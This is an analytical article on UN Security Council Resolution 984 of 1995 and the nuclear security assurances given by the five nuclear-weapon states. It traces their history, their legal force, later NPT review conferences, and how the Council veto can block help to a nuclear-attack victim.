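# UN Security Council Resolution 984 and security assurances that depend on a Council subject to veto

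## What is Resolution 984, and why was it adopted in April 1995?

Resolution 984 is a ten-paragraph text on nuclear weapons that the United Nations Security Council adopted on 11 April 1995, by fifteen votes to none. In the resolution, formally titled *Security assurances* (1995), the Council recognised that states which have renounced nuclear weapons have a legitimate interest in knowing that it will act at once if anyone attacks or threatens them with such weapons. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly sponsored the text. Six days after the vote, a conference opened in New York to decide how long the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons would last.

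The Security Council is the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security, and it can order sanctions that bind every UN member. Five of its fifteen members, the sponsors of Resolution 984, are permanent. The General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. A decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto a non-procedural decision by voting against it. Abstaining does not count as a veto.

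The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has bound its parties since 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the same five countries that hold permanent seats on the Security Council. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Article II, which the United Nations' *Disarmament and Related Matters* summarised while the treaty was still a draft, bars these states from making nuclear weapons, accepting them or control over them from anyone, or seeking help in making them. In exchange, they get cooperation on civil nuclear energy and, in Article VI, a commitment by all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The exchange is unequal because most parties give up nuclear weapons at once, while the five keep theirs and agree to negotiate.

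A government that gives up a weapon its rivals may keep will want to know what happens if one of them uses it. Diplomats address this concern with two kinds of promise. A positive security assurance is a promise to help a state if someone attacks or threatens it with a given weapon. A negative security assurance is a promise not to use the weapon against that state. The state making the promise is the guarantor, and the state receiving it is the assured state.

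### The clause that never reached the treaty

Non-nuclear-weapon states wanted these promises in the NPT. The UN Secretariat's *Developments with Regard to Effective International Arrangements to Assure Non-Nuclear-Weapon States* (1995), a background paper for the New York conference, traces the attempt to the treaty's negotiation in the 1960s. In November 1966 the General Assembly voted 97 to 2 to send the negotiators in Geneva a proposal for a negative assurance that would have covered states with no nuclear weapons on their territory. The non-aligned countries, which belonged to neither Cold War bloc, pressed for a firm guarantee of this kind in the treaty text.

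Egypt went further and drafted an article, but the effort failed. At the UN Security Council's *3514th Meeting* (1995), Egypt's representative Nabil Elaraby said that many states in the mid-1960s had held that any such treaty must include a clause with both positive and negative assurances. He said Egypt submitted its own wording to the Geneva committee in October 1967.

In March 1968, according to the UN Secretariat, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States took the position that security assurances belonged in UN action outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but "in close conjunction with it". One practical complication was that only these three of the five declared nuclear powers took part in the negotiations, so the other two were not there to agree to any clause. Even so, keeping assurances out of the treaty put the non-nuclear states that signed it at a lasting disadvantage,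 because their renunciation of nuclear weapons became a treaty obligation while any assurances they received would have to take a lesser form.

### Resolution 255

The lesser form came on 19 June 1968 as Security Council Resolution 255, sponsored by the same three governments. In the preamble, the UN Security Council (1968) noted that any aggression with nuclear weapons would endanger the peace and security of all states. The UN Secretariat reprinted the three operative paragraphs in full. In the first, the Council recognised that nuclear aggression, or the threat of it, against a non-nuclear-weapon state would create a situation in which the Council, and above all its permanent members with nuclear weapons, would have to act immediately under the UN Charter. The second welcomed the intention of "certain States" to provide or support immediate assistance to a victim that belonged to the NPT.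 The third reaffirmed the right of self-defence already recognised in Article 51 of the Charter. The resolution contained no negative assurance.

The text passed with ten votes in favour, one more than it needed, none against and five abstentions. Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstained, France even though it was itself a nuclear power and a permanent member. *Security Council Gives Assurances in Case of Nuclear Attack* (Aita, 1995), a dispatch for the US government's information agency, wrongly added China to the abstainers. The record of the UN Security Council's *Fourteen Hundred and Thirty-First Meeting* (1968), held the day before the vote, lists China among the fifteen members present, but it was not one of the five that abstained. The government in Taipei then held the Chinese seat, and the government in Beijing, which had nuclear weapons, was not in the United Nations.

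In the 1995 debate, India's representative, Mr. Shah, read the Council parts of the 1968 speeches in which India and France had explained their abstentions. India had argued that nobody should treat an assurance as something given in return for signing a non-proliferation treaty. It said the Charter obliges the Council to protect peace and security without distinguishing between states that adhere to a particular treaty and states that do not, so a promise reserved for NPT members would contradict the Charter. India did not intend to join the NPT and would not have been covered by the promise, but its argument does not depend on that. France's ambassador, Armand Bérard, had objected that the real problem was the existence of the weapons, and that other nations would not get the security to which they were entitled until the nuclear powers had disarmed.

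Elaraby made a simpler and more lasting complaint. He called Resolution 255 "defective and disappointing" from the outset, and said that neither it nor the three sponsors' accompanying declarations added anything to what the Charter already provided. The wording largely supports this. The Council was already responsible for dealing with aggression of any kind, and the paragraph on self-defence repeats a right that states had anyway. Hungary's delegate made the case for the resolution in 1968, saying that it put a potential nuclear aggressor on notice of effective and immediate resistance. That was perhaps a useful political signal, but the resolution created no new procedure for organising the resistance.

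### Twenty-seven years of asking for more

The UN Secretariat reports that many non-aligned states told the sponsors they really wanted a negative assurance. The nuclear-weapon states began giving such assurances in 1978, in separate national declarations. China's was unconditional, but the others had exceptions. Because each nuclear-weapon state had written its own terms, the states receiving the assurances kept asking for a single agreement, as legally binding as their own renunciation of nuclear weapons.

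Non-nuclear-weapon states had sought security assurances in several forums. The disarmament forum in Geneva set up a subsidiary body on the question in 1979 and revived it every year but one up to 1994, without reaching agreement. At the 1990 NPT review conference, Nigeria submitted a draft treaty on non-use, and Egypt submitted a paper proposing to strengthen Resolution 255 with mandatory Council action and sanctions on the attacker. The conference took no action on either proposal and could not agree on a final declaration. Malaysia's representative later said the dispute over assurances was one reason that conference and the 1980 one had failed. In September 1994 eleven states, including Egypt, Indonesia, Iran and Mexico, proposed a protocol to the NPT based on a pledge by the nuclear-weapon states never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear-weapon states. In December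 the General Assembly voted 168 to none to call for an early agreement, with France, the United Kingdom and the United States abstaining.

By then, a new Council resolution also had support beyond the nuclear powers. Non-aligned foreign ministers, meeting in Cairo in mid-1994, had asked for a binding convention and supported a Council resolution with "effective, unconditional and comprehensive" assurances. That autumn, Russian President Boris Yeltsin proposed to the General Assembly that states work on a renewed resolution. This had become possible since 1968 because the Cold War had ended and because France and China had joined the NPT in 1992. For the first time, all five nuclear-weapon states belonged to the treaty whose members they would be reassuring.

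### April 1995

The deadline came from the NPT itself, which required a conference twenty-five years after it came into force. There, a majority of the parties would decide whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or only for a further fixed period or periods. The nuclear-weapon states wanted it to continue indefinitely, but they had only five votes among more than 170 parties. They needed the support of states without nuclear weapons, which for once had something to bargain with.

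China and Russia issued national declarations on security assurances on 5 April. By 6 April, all five governments had sent theirs to the Secretary-General as official documents, and Russia had written to the president of the Council about the five powers' joint proposal. On 6 April in Geneva, all of the five except China joined in a declaration about disarmament under Article VI. The Council met on 11 April. When its president opened the meeting at 1 p.m., members had not yet received the printed draft, although the sponsors had already consulted other delegations about the wording.

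Nine states from outside the Council had asked to speak, and Ukraine went first. Its delegate, Mr. Zlenko, gave the day's best evidence that such promises can change what a state does. Ukraine had joined the NPT four months earlier, and Zlenko said the assurances it had received from the five nuclear powers had played a key role in parliament's decision.

All fifteen Council members voted for the resolution that afternoon, despite considerable reluctance. Nigeria's representative, Ibrahim Gambari, said his delegation had gone along in a spirit of consensus and "without enthusiasm". Indonesia, speaking for the non-aligned parties to the NPT, called the draft an initial step towards a binding instrument. Some of the critics had proposed a stronger text, and several asked how a Council subject to the veto could act against a nuclear-weapon state. Elaraby complained that a matter affecting the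 survival of every non-nuclear-weapon state had gone to a vote without time for broad consultation.

The conference opened on 17 April, and on 11 May it decided, without a vote, that the NPT would remain in force indefinitely, as the nuclear-weapon states had wanted. The assured states lost their leverage because there would be no later expiry date at which to ask for better terms. They also could not easily amend the treaty because, as Malaysia's delegate had reminded the Council in April, any amendment requires the agreement of all five nuclear-weapon states.

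### Were the sponsors buying votes?

Some speakers at the Council's 11 April meeting thought the resolution was meant to win support for extending the NPT. Shah said India was sceptical about the motive for holding the debate. He said the nuclear powers had produced Resolution 255 in 1968 while canvassing for signatures to the treaty and were now, "in a repeat of history", canvassing for votes to extend it. Elaraby thought the rush to adopt the text a week before the conference was "no doubt" meant to sway the outcome. Malaysia's representative, Razali Ismail, called the initiative "too little too late" and its motives "patently clear".

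The American delegate, Edward Gnehm, said the assurances were "not linked to the extension question", but that the United States hoped others would see the resolution as a further argument for indefinite extension.

The denial was true in a narrow sense, since none of the ten paragraphs mentions extension, and an NPT member could vote for a fixed period in May and still be covered by the assurances. But it is hard to accept as an explanation of the timing. France's ambassador, Jean-Bernard Mérimée, told the same meeting that the resolution reflected the nuclear powers' common desire to promote the treaty's "universality and indefinite extension". Delegates who liked the text, including Romania's, Italy's and Germany's, praised it for that reason. Aita, writing for the US government's own information service, filed the story that day under a line describing the vote as "tied to upcoming NPT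 extension conference", and reported that many parties considered the assurances crucial to an indefinite extension.

The coming vote probably explains why the resolution appeared in April 1995, but non-nuclear-weapon states had been asking for stronger assurances since before the NPT existed. A promise made to win votes can still be worth having, though the motive helps explain what the sponsors left out. They needed to satisfy a majority at a conference, which is easier than satisfying a government that expects an attack.

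### What had changed since 1968

The sponsors' speeches repeatedly used the words "for the first time", and some of these claims were justified. Five nuclear-weapon states sponsored Resolution 984, while three had sponsored the 1968 resolution. The wider sponsorship mattered because any permanent member can block the Council, and in 1968 neither France nor the government in Beijing had promised to seek Council help for a victim of nuclear aggression. By 1995 all five had made that promise.

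The resolution also brought both kinds of assurance into one document, which Resolution 255 had not done, but it joined them rather loosely. The Council set out the positive assurance itself. For the negative ones, it only took note "with appreciation" of the five national statements, whose exact terms stayed in five separate letters. Gnehm described the assurances as incorporated "directly or by reference". In Razali's view, taking note of the negative assurances amounted to saying nothing about them. The speakers who had hoped for one common formula still did not have it.

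The most concrete addition was a list of the help a victim might receive. In Resolution 255, adopted in 1968, the Council had mentioned only "immediate assistance". In the 1995 text it also mentioned an investigation and measures to settle the dispute and restore peace. It invited member states to respond if a victim of a nuclear attack asked for technical, medical, scientific or humanitarian aid, and said it intended to recommend procedures for compensation from the aggressor. Elaraby, otherwise among the harshest critics in the room, considered the fuller treatment of assistance, the passage on compensation and the backing of all five permanent members improvements on Resolution 255. But he objected that the list dealt with the aftermath of an attack. He said the draft read as if the Council's job were to expect another Chernobyl, the 1986 reactor accident in Soviet Ukraine, when it ought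 to be anticipating a nuclear threat.

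## What did the resolution and the five declarations commit anyone to do?

Resolution 984 did not oblige any state or the Security Council to help the victim of a nuclear attack. The closest its text comes to a commitment is a promise by the five permanent members to raise the matter in the Council and ask it to act. The United States and the United Kingdom went a little further in their own declarations.

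Each operative paragraph of a UN Security Council resolution opens with a verb, which usually shows whether the Council is giving an order, making a request or offering a comment. To bind states, the Council normally uses "decides" or "demands". None of the ten operative paragraphs of Resolution 984 opens with either word.

| Paragraph | Verb | Whose conduct it concerns | What it contains | Does a new duty arise? |
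|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Takes note with appreciation" | The five nuclear-weapon states | A reference to their national statements | No. The statements keep whatever legal force they already had. |
| 2 | "Recognizes" | The Council, above all its permanent members | The legitimate interest of non-nuclear-weapon states in an assurance of immediate action | No. An interest in an assurance is not a right to the action. |
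| 3 | "Recognizes further" | Any state, and the five permanent members | Any state may bring a case to the Council; the five "will" do so and will seek Council action | Arguably, for the five, but only to raise the case and ask for help. |
| 4 | "Notes" | The Council | Its power to investigate, settle the dispute and restore peace | No. The Council already had these powers. |
| 5 | "Invites"; "affirms its readiness to consider" | All UN members; the Council | Technical, medical, scientific or humanitarian aid, if the victim asks | No |
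| 6 | "Expresses its intention to recommend" | The Council | Procedures for compensation from the aggressor | No |
| 7 | "Welcomes the intention" | "Certain States", unnamed | Immediate assistance, which those states would "provide or support" | No |
| 8 | "Urges" | All states | Disarmament negotiations | No. NPT parties already had this duty under Article VI. |
| 9 | "Reaffirms" | All UN members | The right of individual and collective self-defence | No. Other states may defend the victim but need not. |
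| 10 | "Underlines" | The Council | The continuing concern of these issues to the Council | No |

In paragraph 2, the words "will act immediately" describe an assurance that non-nuclear-weapon states have a legitimate interest in receiving. The Council recognized that interest but did not give the assurance. Egypt's Elaraby objected to this wording at the Security Council meeting on 11 April. He wanted the Council to guarantee a threatened state's independence and its people's survival "as a matter of right and not as a recognition of an interest". Botswana's delegate, Mr. Legwaila, also insisted on the word "right".

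The paragraphs also differ in when they apply. Paragraphs 2, 3 and 7 cover both a nuclear attack and the threat of one, while paragraphs 5 and 6, on practical aid (such as medical teams) and compensation, apply only after an attack. A government threatened with nuclear attack could expect the five to raise its case and hope for assistance from the unnamed states in paragraph 7.

Even Elaraby read paragraphs 5 and 6 too generously. He told the Council that they recognised a victim's right to compensation, but the Council had only stated an intention to recommend procedures.

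### From raising a case to delivering help

Before help can reach a victim through the Council, a government has to bring the attack to the Council's attention, and someone has to propose a response and work for its adoption. The Council then has to vote to adopt it, and states have to deliver the doctors, money, equipment or troops. It is easy to mistake a promise about one of these steps for a promise about all of them. Hungary's delegate, Mr. Molnár, said the draft would give his country "genuine guarantees".

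In paragraph 3, the Council recognised that the five permanent members will bring a case to its attention immediately and will "seek Council action" to assist the victim. Bringing a case requires little of a government, and Article 35 of the UN Charter already allows any member to do it, so the victim gains little beyond knowing that it would not have to look for a sponsor. The promise to seek action is worth more. A permanent member that asked the Council to help a victim and then voted against the help would plainly be acting in bad faith, so the promise arguably rules out obstruction. But this is an inference, because none of the five made any commitment about how it would vote.

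Nobody promised that the Council would decide to act. No single member controls the outcome of a vote, but the Council could have stated in advance what kind of response it would make, as Egypt and others had asked. Most of the sponsors described the text cautiously. Gnehm, for the United States, referred to measures that the Council "will consider taking" and said that after a nuclear attack it would be "immediately involved". Britain's Sir David Hannay spoke of measures "which might be taken", and France's Mérimée of measures that the Council "may take". Only Russia's delegate, Sergei Lavrov, said that the Council and the nuclear-weapon states would undertake the listed assistance, at least in the interpreter's English, but the text supports the other sponsors' more modest descriptions.

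The five states made no joint promise to provide assistance. In paragraph 7, the Council welcomed the intention of "certain States" to do so, repeating a phrase from Resolution 255. It did not name those states, so readers have to identify them from the national declarations.

### What each government declared

The declarations before the UN Security Council differ considerably, although Hannay said that the five powers had provided "a common positive security assurance".

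France made the clearest procedural promise. It pledged to "immediately inform the Security Council and act within the Council" so that the Council would take immediate steps to help. Mérimée said that some delegations had doubted during the consultations whether the joint commitments would ensure that a case reached the Council at all, and that the French pledge should remove that doubt.

China undertook to act within the Council to ensure that the Council helps the victim and "imposes strict and effective sanctions on the attacking State". China cannot impose UN sanctions alone, so it promised to work for them. Neither the resolution nor any of the other four declarations mentions sanctions, which are the only specific penalty for the attacker in the five declarations apart from compensation. China also covered more states than the others did, because it included countries outside the NPT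 that had made a comparable binding commitment not to make or acquire nuclear explosives.

The United Kingdom reaffirmed its "intention" to seek immediate Council action. It also said it would be prepared to respond if a victim of an actual attack asked for technical, medical, scientific or humanitarian assistance, and it did not make this offer conditional on a Council decision.

The United States affirmed its intention to "provide or support immediate assistance, in accordance with the Charter", after either an attack or a threat. This is the broadest offer in the five texts, because it isn't limited to medicine or relief and could include military help. It is also the vaguest, since a government could honour it by supporting somebody else's relief effort. The American and British declarations, unlike the resolution, also warn that any nuclear aggressor "must be aware" that states will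 counter its actions effectively with measures under the Charter.

Russia's positive assurance is the hardest to find. A compilation of the five declarations gives only a non-use pledge for Russia, and Lavrov quoted nothing else from the Russian text when he addressed the Council. But he also said that all five states had provided both positive and negative assurances, and Russia had sponsored paragraph 3. Russia's promise to raise a case in the Council and seek action therefore seems to rest on the resolution and Lavrov's speech. Paragraph 3 also matters for the other states, because only France explicitly included both parts of that promise in its own declaration.

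China's non-use pledge has no exceptions. The other four pledges do not apply if a non-nuclear-weapon state, in alliance or association with a nuclear-weapon state, carries out or sustains an invasion or other attack on the state that made the pledge, its forces, its allies or a state it has promised to protect.

The promise of help may also depend on whether the victim is complying with the NPT. The American declaration requires parties to comply with the treaty to be eligible for "any benefits of adherence", and Gnehm told the Council that the assurances were for states in full compliance. Britain said it would not consider its own assurance applicable to a state in material breach. Neither government said who would decide whether a breach had occurred. A guarantor that had already accused the victim of violating the treaty could therefore cite the alleged breach as a reason not to help.

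### Did the Council make a binding decision?

Under Article 25 of the Charter, UN members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. Much of what the Council adopts is not a decision in this sense. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, explained how to tell the difference in a 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, which South Africa was then occupying in defiance of the UN.

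The Court rejected the view that only enforcement measures under Chapter VII of the Charter are binding. Chapter VII allows the Council to impose sanctions or authorise force once it has determined, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Court held that whether a resolution binds depends on its terms, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions the Council invoked and any other relevant circumstances. It found a 1970 resolution binding even though the Council had not invoked Chapter VII and had used the verbs "declares" and "calls upon". The absence of "decides" and of any reference to Chapter VII is therefore evidence that Resolution 984 is not binding, but it is not conclusive.

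The rest of the Court's test supports the same conclusion. The resolution uses the language of recognition, invitation and intention. During the discussions, the non-aligned states proposed language requiring immediate Council measures, but the sponsors left it out. The only Charter article the Council named was Article 51, on self-defence, which permits states to act but does not require them to. The circumstances also differ from those of Namibia, where the Council was telling governments how to behave towards an existing illegal situation. In April 1995, it was making a general statement about an attack that had not occurred.

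Paragraph 3 is hard to interpret because it uses the word "will". But the Council only "recognizes" what the five states will do and does not instruct them to do it, so any duty they have comes from their own promises.

### The missing finding and the missing trigger

Egypt and Iran objected, in almost the same words, that the draft did not determine in advance that a nuclear attack or threat constitutes a threat to international peace and security, and that it had no trigger to ensure that the Council responded. Egypt's delegate, Mr. Elaraby, wanted the Council to make that determination and to provide that any such attack or threat would automatically bring an immediate response. Iran's delegate, Mr. Kharrazi, said the Council should be prepared to use "all necessary means" in a victim's defence. Indonesia's representative, Mr. Wisnumurti, said that the non-aligned states had offered wording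 for the determination and that its omission made the measures in the draft "insignificant".

The Council did put something similar in the preamble, where it considered that aggression with the use of nuclear weapons "would endanger international peace and security". This falls short of what Egypt and Iran wanted. Article 39 refers to a "threat to the peace", whereas "endanger" is the language of Chapter VI, under which the Council investigates disputes and recommends ways to settle them. The preamble also omits threats to use nuclear weapons.

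A prior finding of a threat to the peace would probably not have helped much after an actual nuclear strike, because few governments could deny that such a threat existed. It would have mattered more where a state had only threatened to use nuclear weapons, since governments can dispute whether a statement is blackmail or ordinary deterrence. The Council faced no obvious legal obstacle to making the finding in advance. In Resolution 1540, in 2004, it affirmed that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons constitutes a threat to international peace and security, and it imposed duties on all states under Chapter VII.

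A trigger is more difficult because a finding that peace is under threat does not determine which measures the Council takes, and the members would still have to vote on them. Elaraby therefore asked for "a degree of automaticity".

The critics disagreed with one another about the underlying problem. Elaraby thought the Council had to distinguish sharply between nuclear and conventional threats, because the Charter's drafters had not foreseen nuclear weapons and its ordinary procedures were too weak to deal with them. Malaysia's Razali held that "aggression is aggression" and that Articles 39, 41 and 42 already required the Council to help any victim, whatever the weapon. He also shared India's objection to a promise reserved for NPT members. Razali is more persuasive about the Council's general responsibility, but that responsibility does not include the timetable or the prescribed response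 that Elaraby was asking for.

Razali also objected to the paragraph on self-defence because he thought a state could cite it to justify using nuclear weapons while claiming to defend itself. He pointed out that the nuclear-weapon states sit on the body that decides whether an act is aggression or self-defence. The paragraph seems to have a more benign purpose in the declarations, where Britain, France and the United States each reaffirmed the right of self-defence in connection with a nuclear attack on a UN member. That right would allow other states to help the victim before the Council acted.

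### Can a government bind itself by declaration?

A state can take on a legal obligation without signing a treaty. The International Court of Justice held this in 1974 in the *Nuclear Tests* cases, which Australia and New Zealand had brought against France over its atmospheric tests in the Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president and his ministers said publicly that the tests would end after that year's series. The Court ruled that these statements bound France. A public declaration creates an obligation if the state making it intends to be bound, and no other state has to accept it or give anything in return. The Court added that judges should interpret a statement restrictively when it limits a state's freedom of action.

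The five declarations meet part of this test easily. The governments made them publicly and in writing, and identified the states that would benefit. Some also use words a government might choose if it meant to bind itself: China "undertakes", France "pledges", and Britain called its non-use promise an "undertaking".

The evidence about intention is more mixed. In their positive assurances, Britain and the United States stated what they intended to do. Gnehm described the negative assurances as "explanations of the circumstances under which we will not use nuclear weapons", which sounds more like a statement of policy than an obligation. China's delegate, Li Zhaoxing, called the resolution only one step towards a "legally binding international instrument", and his government's declaration urged other states to conclude one. This suggests China did not think the April package was such an instrument.

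A later judgment weakens the case for obligation. In 1986, a chamber of the Court found that a statement by Mali's head of state did not bind his country in a border dispute with Burkina Faso, because nothing had prevented the two countries from making a formal agreement in the normal way. The same reasoning fits the nuclear-weapon states. Non-nuclear-weapon states had been asking them for a formal agreement for decades, and the nuclear-weapon states knew how to make one. Razali found it ironic that they had accepted binding non-use commitments in a protocol to the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone, while offering the rest of the world only declarations.

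The intended beneficiaries did not claim to have received anything binding. Wisnumurti called the declarations "unilateral and non-binding" and warned that a nuclear-weapon state might withdraw its promise once fighting began. Martínez Blanco of Honduras also said that unilateral statements were not legally binding, and Razali said that the five texts were "devoid of legal force". Under the 1974 judgment, the recipients' opinion does not decide whether a declaration is binding. But a government that had publicly denied in 1995 that a legal obligation existed would find it awkward to tell a court later that it had relied on one.

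The International Court of Justice discussed the declarations in its July 1996 advisory opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons. It wrote that each of the five states had undertaken to refer a nuclear attack or threat to the Council and to act there to obtain help for the victim, and it treated the differences in their wording as minor. It did not rule on whether these undertakings were legally binding. The Court was considering whether international law prohibits all use of nuclear weapons, and on that question the declarations helped the nuclear-weapon states. The Court observed that those states had reserved the right to use the weapons in certain circumstances and that the Security Council had not objected. In paragraph 1 of Resolution 984, the Council had expressed appreciation for the declarations.

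On balance, China's and France's promises can reasonably be considered binding, as can the non-use pledges, while the case for the British and American statements of intention is weaker. Even a binding promise to seek assistance may do little for a victim, because a permanent member could fully keep it by informing the Council, arguing for assistance and voting for it, and the victim could still receive nothing.

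### The demand for a treaty

A binding promise of non-use would avoid that difficulty because it would not depend on the Council. Each nuclear-weapon state would be bound directly and would break the promise by using the weapon. Germany's delegate, Mr. Henze, told the Council that since the Cold War the debate had shifted from negative to positive assurances. If so, the shift did not last, since the main demand in the following decades was for a treaty on negative assurances.

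The NPT conference acknowledged the demand in May 1995, on the day it extended the treaty indefinitely. In a decision on principles and objectives, the parties noted Resolution 984 and the five declarations. On security assurances, they committed themselves only to considering "further steps", which "could take the form of an internationally legally binding instrument".

The 2000 review conference adopted the strongest later wording, agreeing that legally binding assurances from the five nuclear-weapon states would strengthen the non-proliferation regime. It asked for recommendations in time for the 2005 conference, which ended without agreement on substance. In 2010, the parties called on the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, to begin discussions "not excluding" a binding instrument, but no such treaty has followed.

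Nuclear-weapon states had reasons for resisting a common text. Ukraine's Zlenko said in 1995 that differences between their military doctrines had blocked even a joint declaration. Gnehm argued that only "realistic, serious and feasible" assurances could be credible. This is reasonable, because a promise is hard to believe if it contradicts a government's own war plans. Pakistan's delegate, Mr. Kamal, countered that conditional assurances let each guarantor interpret the conditions for itself, while a state under threat needs to know beforehand whether the promise covers it.

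Security assurances were still on the agenda of the 2026 review conference, thirty-one years after the vote. The conference's allocation of work, reproduced in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), lists Resolutions 255 and 984 by number, followed by "effective international arrangements" to protect non-nuclear-weapon states. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a first draft on 6 May. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, described it in *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) as a concise 13-page text. A revised draft followed a week later. According to the association's *Into the Final Week*, many delegations used the debate on the revised draft to repeat positions that they knew others would reject. The association expected Viet to look for a middle ground or drop whole paragraphs.

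Viet shortened the text considerably. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compared the first draft with the fourth and last revision and listed the wording he had removed or weakened, including "stronger formulations on legally binding negative security assurances" and language on no first use and the urgency of disarmament.

Despite the concession, Viet announced on 22 May that there was no consensus and that he would not put the document forward. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) reported in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on language criticising Iran. Iran rejected the sentence and wanted the document to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Those attacks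 fell outside the 1995 assurances because the attackers had not used nuclear weapons.

It was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed outcome. The draft rules of procedure allowed a two-thirds vote on matters of substance once all efforts at consensus had failed, so a large majority could in principle have put its demand for binding assurances on record. No vote took place, and one would not have bound any of the five nuclear-weapon states. The next conference is due in 2031.

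## Why can one permanent member stop the promised help?

Almost anything the Security Council might do for the victim of a nuclear attack requires a non-procedural decision, which any permanent member can veto. Under Article 27 of the United Nations Charter, procedural decisions need nine votes from any members, while all others need nine "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". But a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, or under a paragraph of Article 52 on settling local disputes through regional bodies.

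The duty to abstain does not extend to votes on enforcement under Chapter VII. A permanent member that had just used a nuclear weapon would have to abstain when the Council voted on an investigation, but it could veto every measure to stop or punish the attack.

A proposal can also fail without a veto. Even if all five permanent members support it, it needs votes from at least four elected members to pass. Any seven members can block it by withholding their votes, but a permanent member can veto it alone.

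### Why the great powers insisted on the veto

The United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China planned the United Nations at Dumbarton Oaks in 1944, but could not agree on whether a great power should have a veto in a matter that involved it. The Soviet Union insisted that it should, and President Roosevelt appealed directly to Stalin without success, according to an EBSCO reference account. The compromise reached at Yalta in February 1945 required parties to a dispute to abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement but let them vote on enforcement.

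Smaller states tried to restrict the veto at the San Francisco conference that spring and failed, as the University of San Francisco's *The 1945 San Francisco UNCIO Conference* recounts. Time magazine reported during the conference that the great powers treated the Yalta agreement as fixed and were arguing only about how to interpret it. Four of them wanted to make small concessions to the smaller nations' objections, while the Soviet Union held to the letter of the agreement. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024), a law journal article, notes that there had been debate over whether the veto should exist, how far it should reach and which states should have it.

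The four governments that sponsored the conference explained their position in a joint statement, which France endorsed. The United Nations' *Article 27*, an official study of the Council's voting practice up to 1954, reprints the statement. The sponsors compared the Council with that of the League of Nations, where any member could block most substantive decisions. By that comparison, they were taking the veto away from the smaller members and letting the great powers keep the one they had always had. They also argued that the permanent members, with their primary responsibility for peace, could not be expected to "assume the obligation to act in so serious a matter" because of a decision they had not supported.

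This argument justifies letting a government refuse to send forces on other governments' orders, but not letting it stop the Council from organising help from everyone else. A rule that let a dissenting member opt out would have met the stated concern.

A better argument, which the sponsors did not spell out, is that a Council order to use force against one of them would mean a war between great powers. The danger would be even greater if that power had just used a nuclear weapon. Few governments would be willing to send troops to the victim of an attack by one of the five, so abolishing the veto would not by itself bring military help. But it would let the Council identify the attacker, impose sanctions and organise relief.

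### From the victim's letter to the use of force

If a state attacks a non-nuclear-weapon state with a nuclear weapon, the victim can write to the Council under Article 35 without a vote. The five permanent members have said that they will raise the case too.

The Council then has to put the attack on its agenda, which is a procedural decision. *Procedural Vote*, published by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, lists agenda items and the convening of meetings among the matters that members have come to accept as procedural. China and Russia voted against an agenda on North Korea in December of 2014, 2015 and 2016, and lost each time. According to the organisation's *Procedural Vote from 1992 on*, the agenda passed with eleven votes in 2014 but with exactly nine in each of the next two years, so one more abstention would have defeated it in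 either year.

Such defeats are rare. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2018) counted 21 procedural votes of all kinds between 1990 and 2017, of which 18 succeeded. The nine votes would be almost certain after a nuclear explosion but less so after a threat, because the accused government could describe the threat as ordinary deterrence.

A permanent member cannot block debate. The sponsors of the San Francisco conference stated that no single member could prevent the Council from discussing a dispute brought to it or from hearing the parties. Article 32 requires the Council to invite any party to the dispute that is not a Council member to join the discussion without voting, so a victim outside the Council can still accuse its attacker there.

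The veto first applies when the Council tries to act on the accusation, even if only to investigate it. In 1945 the sponsors argued that an investigation could begin "a chain of events" leading to enforcement. If the Council found that the situation endangered peace, it would have to take further steps and could not easily stop. The sponsors concluded that the permanent members had to agree from the start.

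Early practice followed that reasoning. In September 1946 a permanent member vetoed a proposal for a commission to investigate a Ukrainian complaint against Greece. In May 1948 supporters of an inquiry into events in Czechoslovakia tried to avoid the veto by proposing only a sub-committee to hear evidence, which they said was a procedural matter. When the Council voted on whether the proposal was procedural, a permanent member voted no, and the Council's French president ruled that this vote made the proposal non-procedural and therefore subject to veto. The same member then vetoed the proposal itself, although nine of the Council's then eleven members had voted for it.

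Diplomats call this manoeuvre the double veto. The San Francisco statement provided for it by requiring all the permanent members to agree before the Council could treat a disputed matter as procedural. The manoeuvre failed in September 1950, when the Council's British president declared a proposal to invite a representative from Beijing procedural, over a permanent member's objection, and the Council let the ruling stand. The wording of a proposal can also expose it to a veto. In June 1946 the Council failed to keep the question of Spain on its list of pending matters, after a permanent member argued that the proposal's preamble contained substantive conclusions. Governments helping the victim of a nuclear attack would be wise to keep any finding about the attack out of a motion to discuss it.

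Council procedure remains contentious. Sievers and Daws's *Update Website of The Procedure of the UN Security Council* discusses two agenda votes from March 2024 under the heading of the double veto.

### A duty to abstain that nobody enforces

An investigation falls under Chapter VI, so an attacker on the Council ought to abstain. This is the only step where the Charter could take away its veto. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014) lists four conditions for the duty to abstain. The Council must be taking a non-procedural decision, and its basis must be Chapter VI or Article 52(3). A dispute must also exist, and the member concerned must be one of the parties. A permanent member can contest the last two by claiming that there is only a "situation", not a dispute, or that it is not a party.

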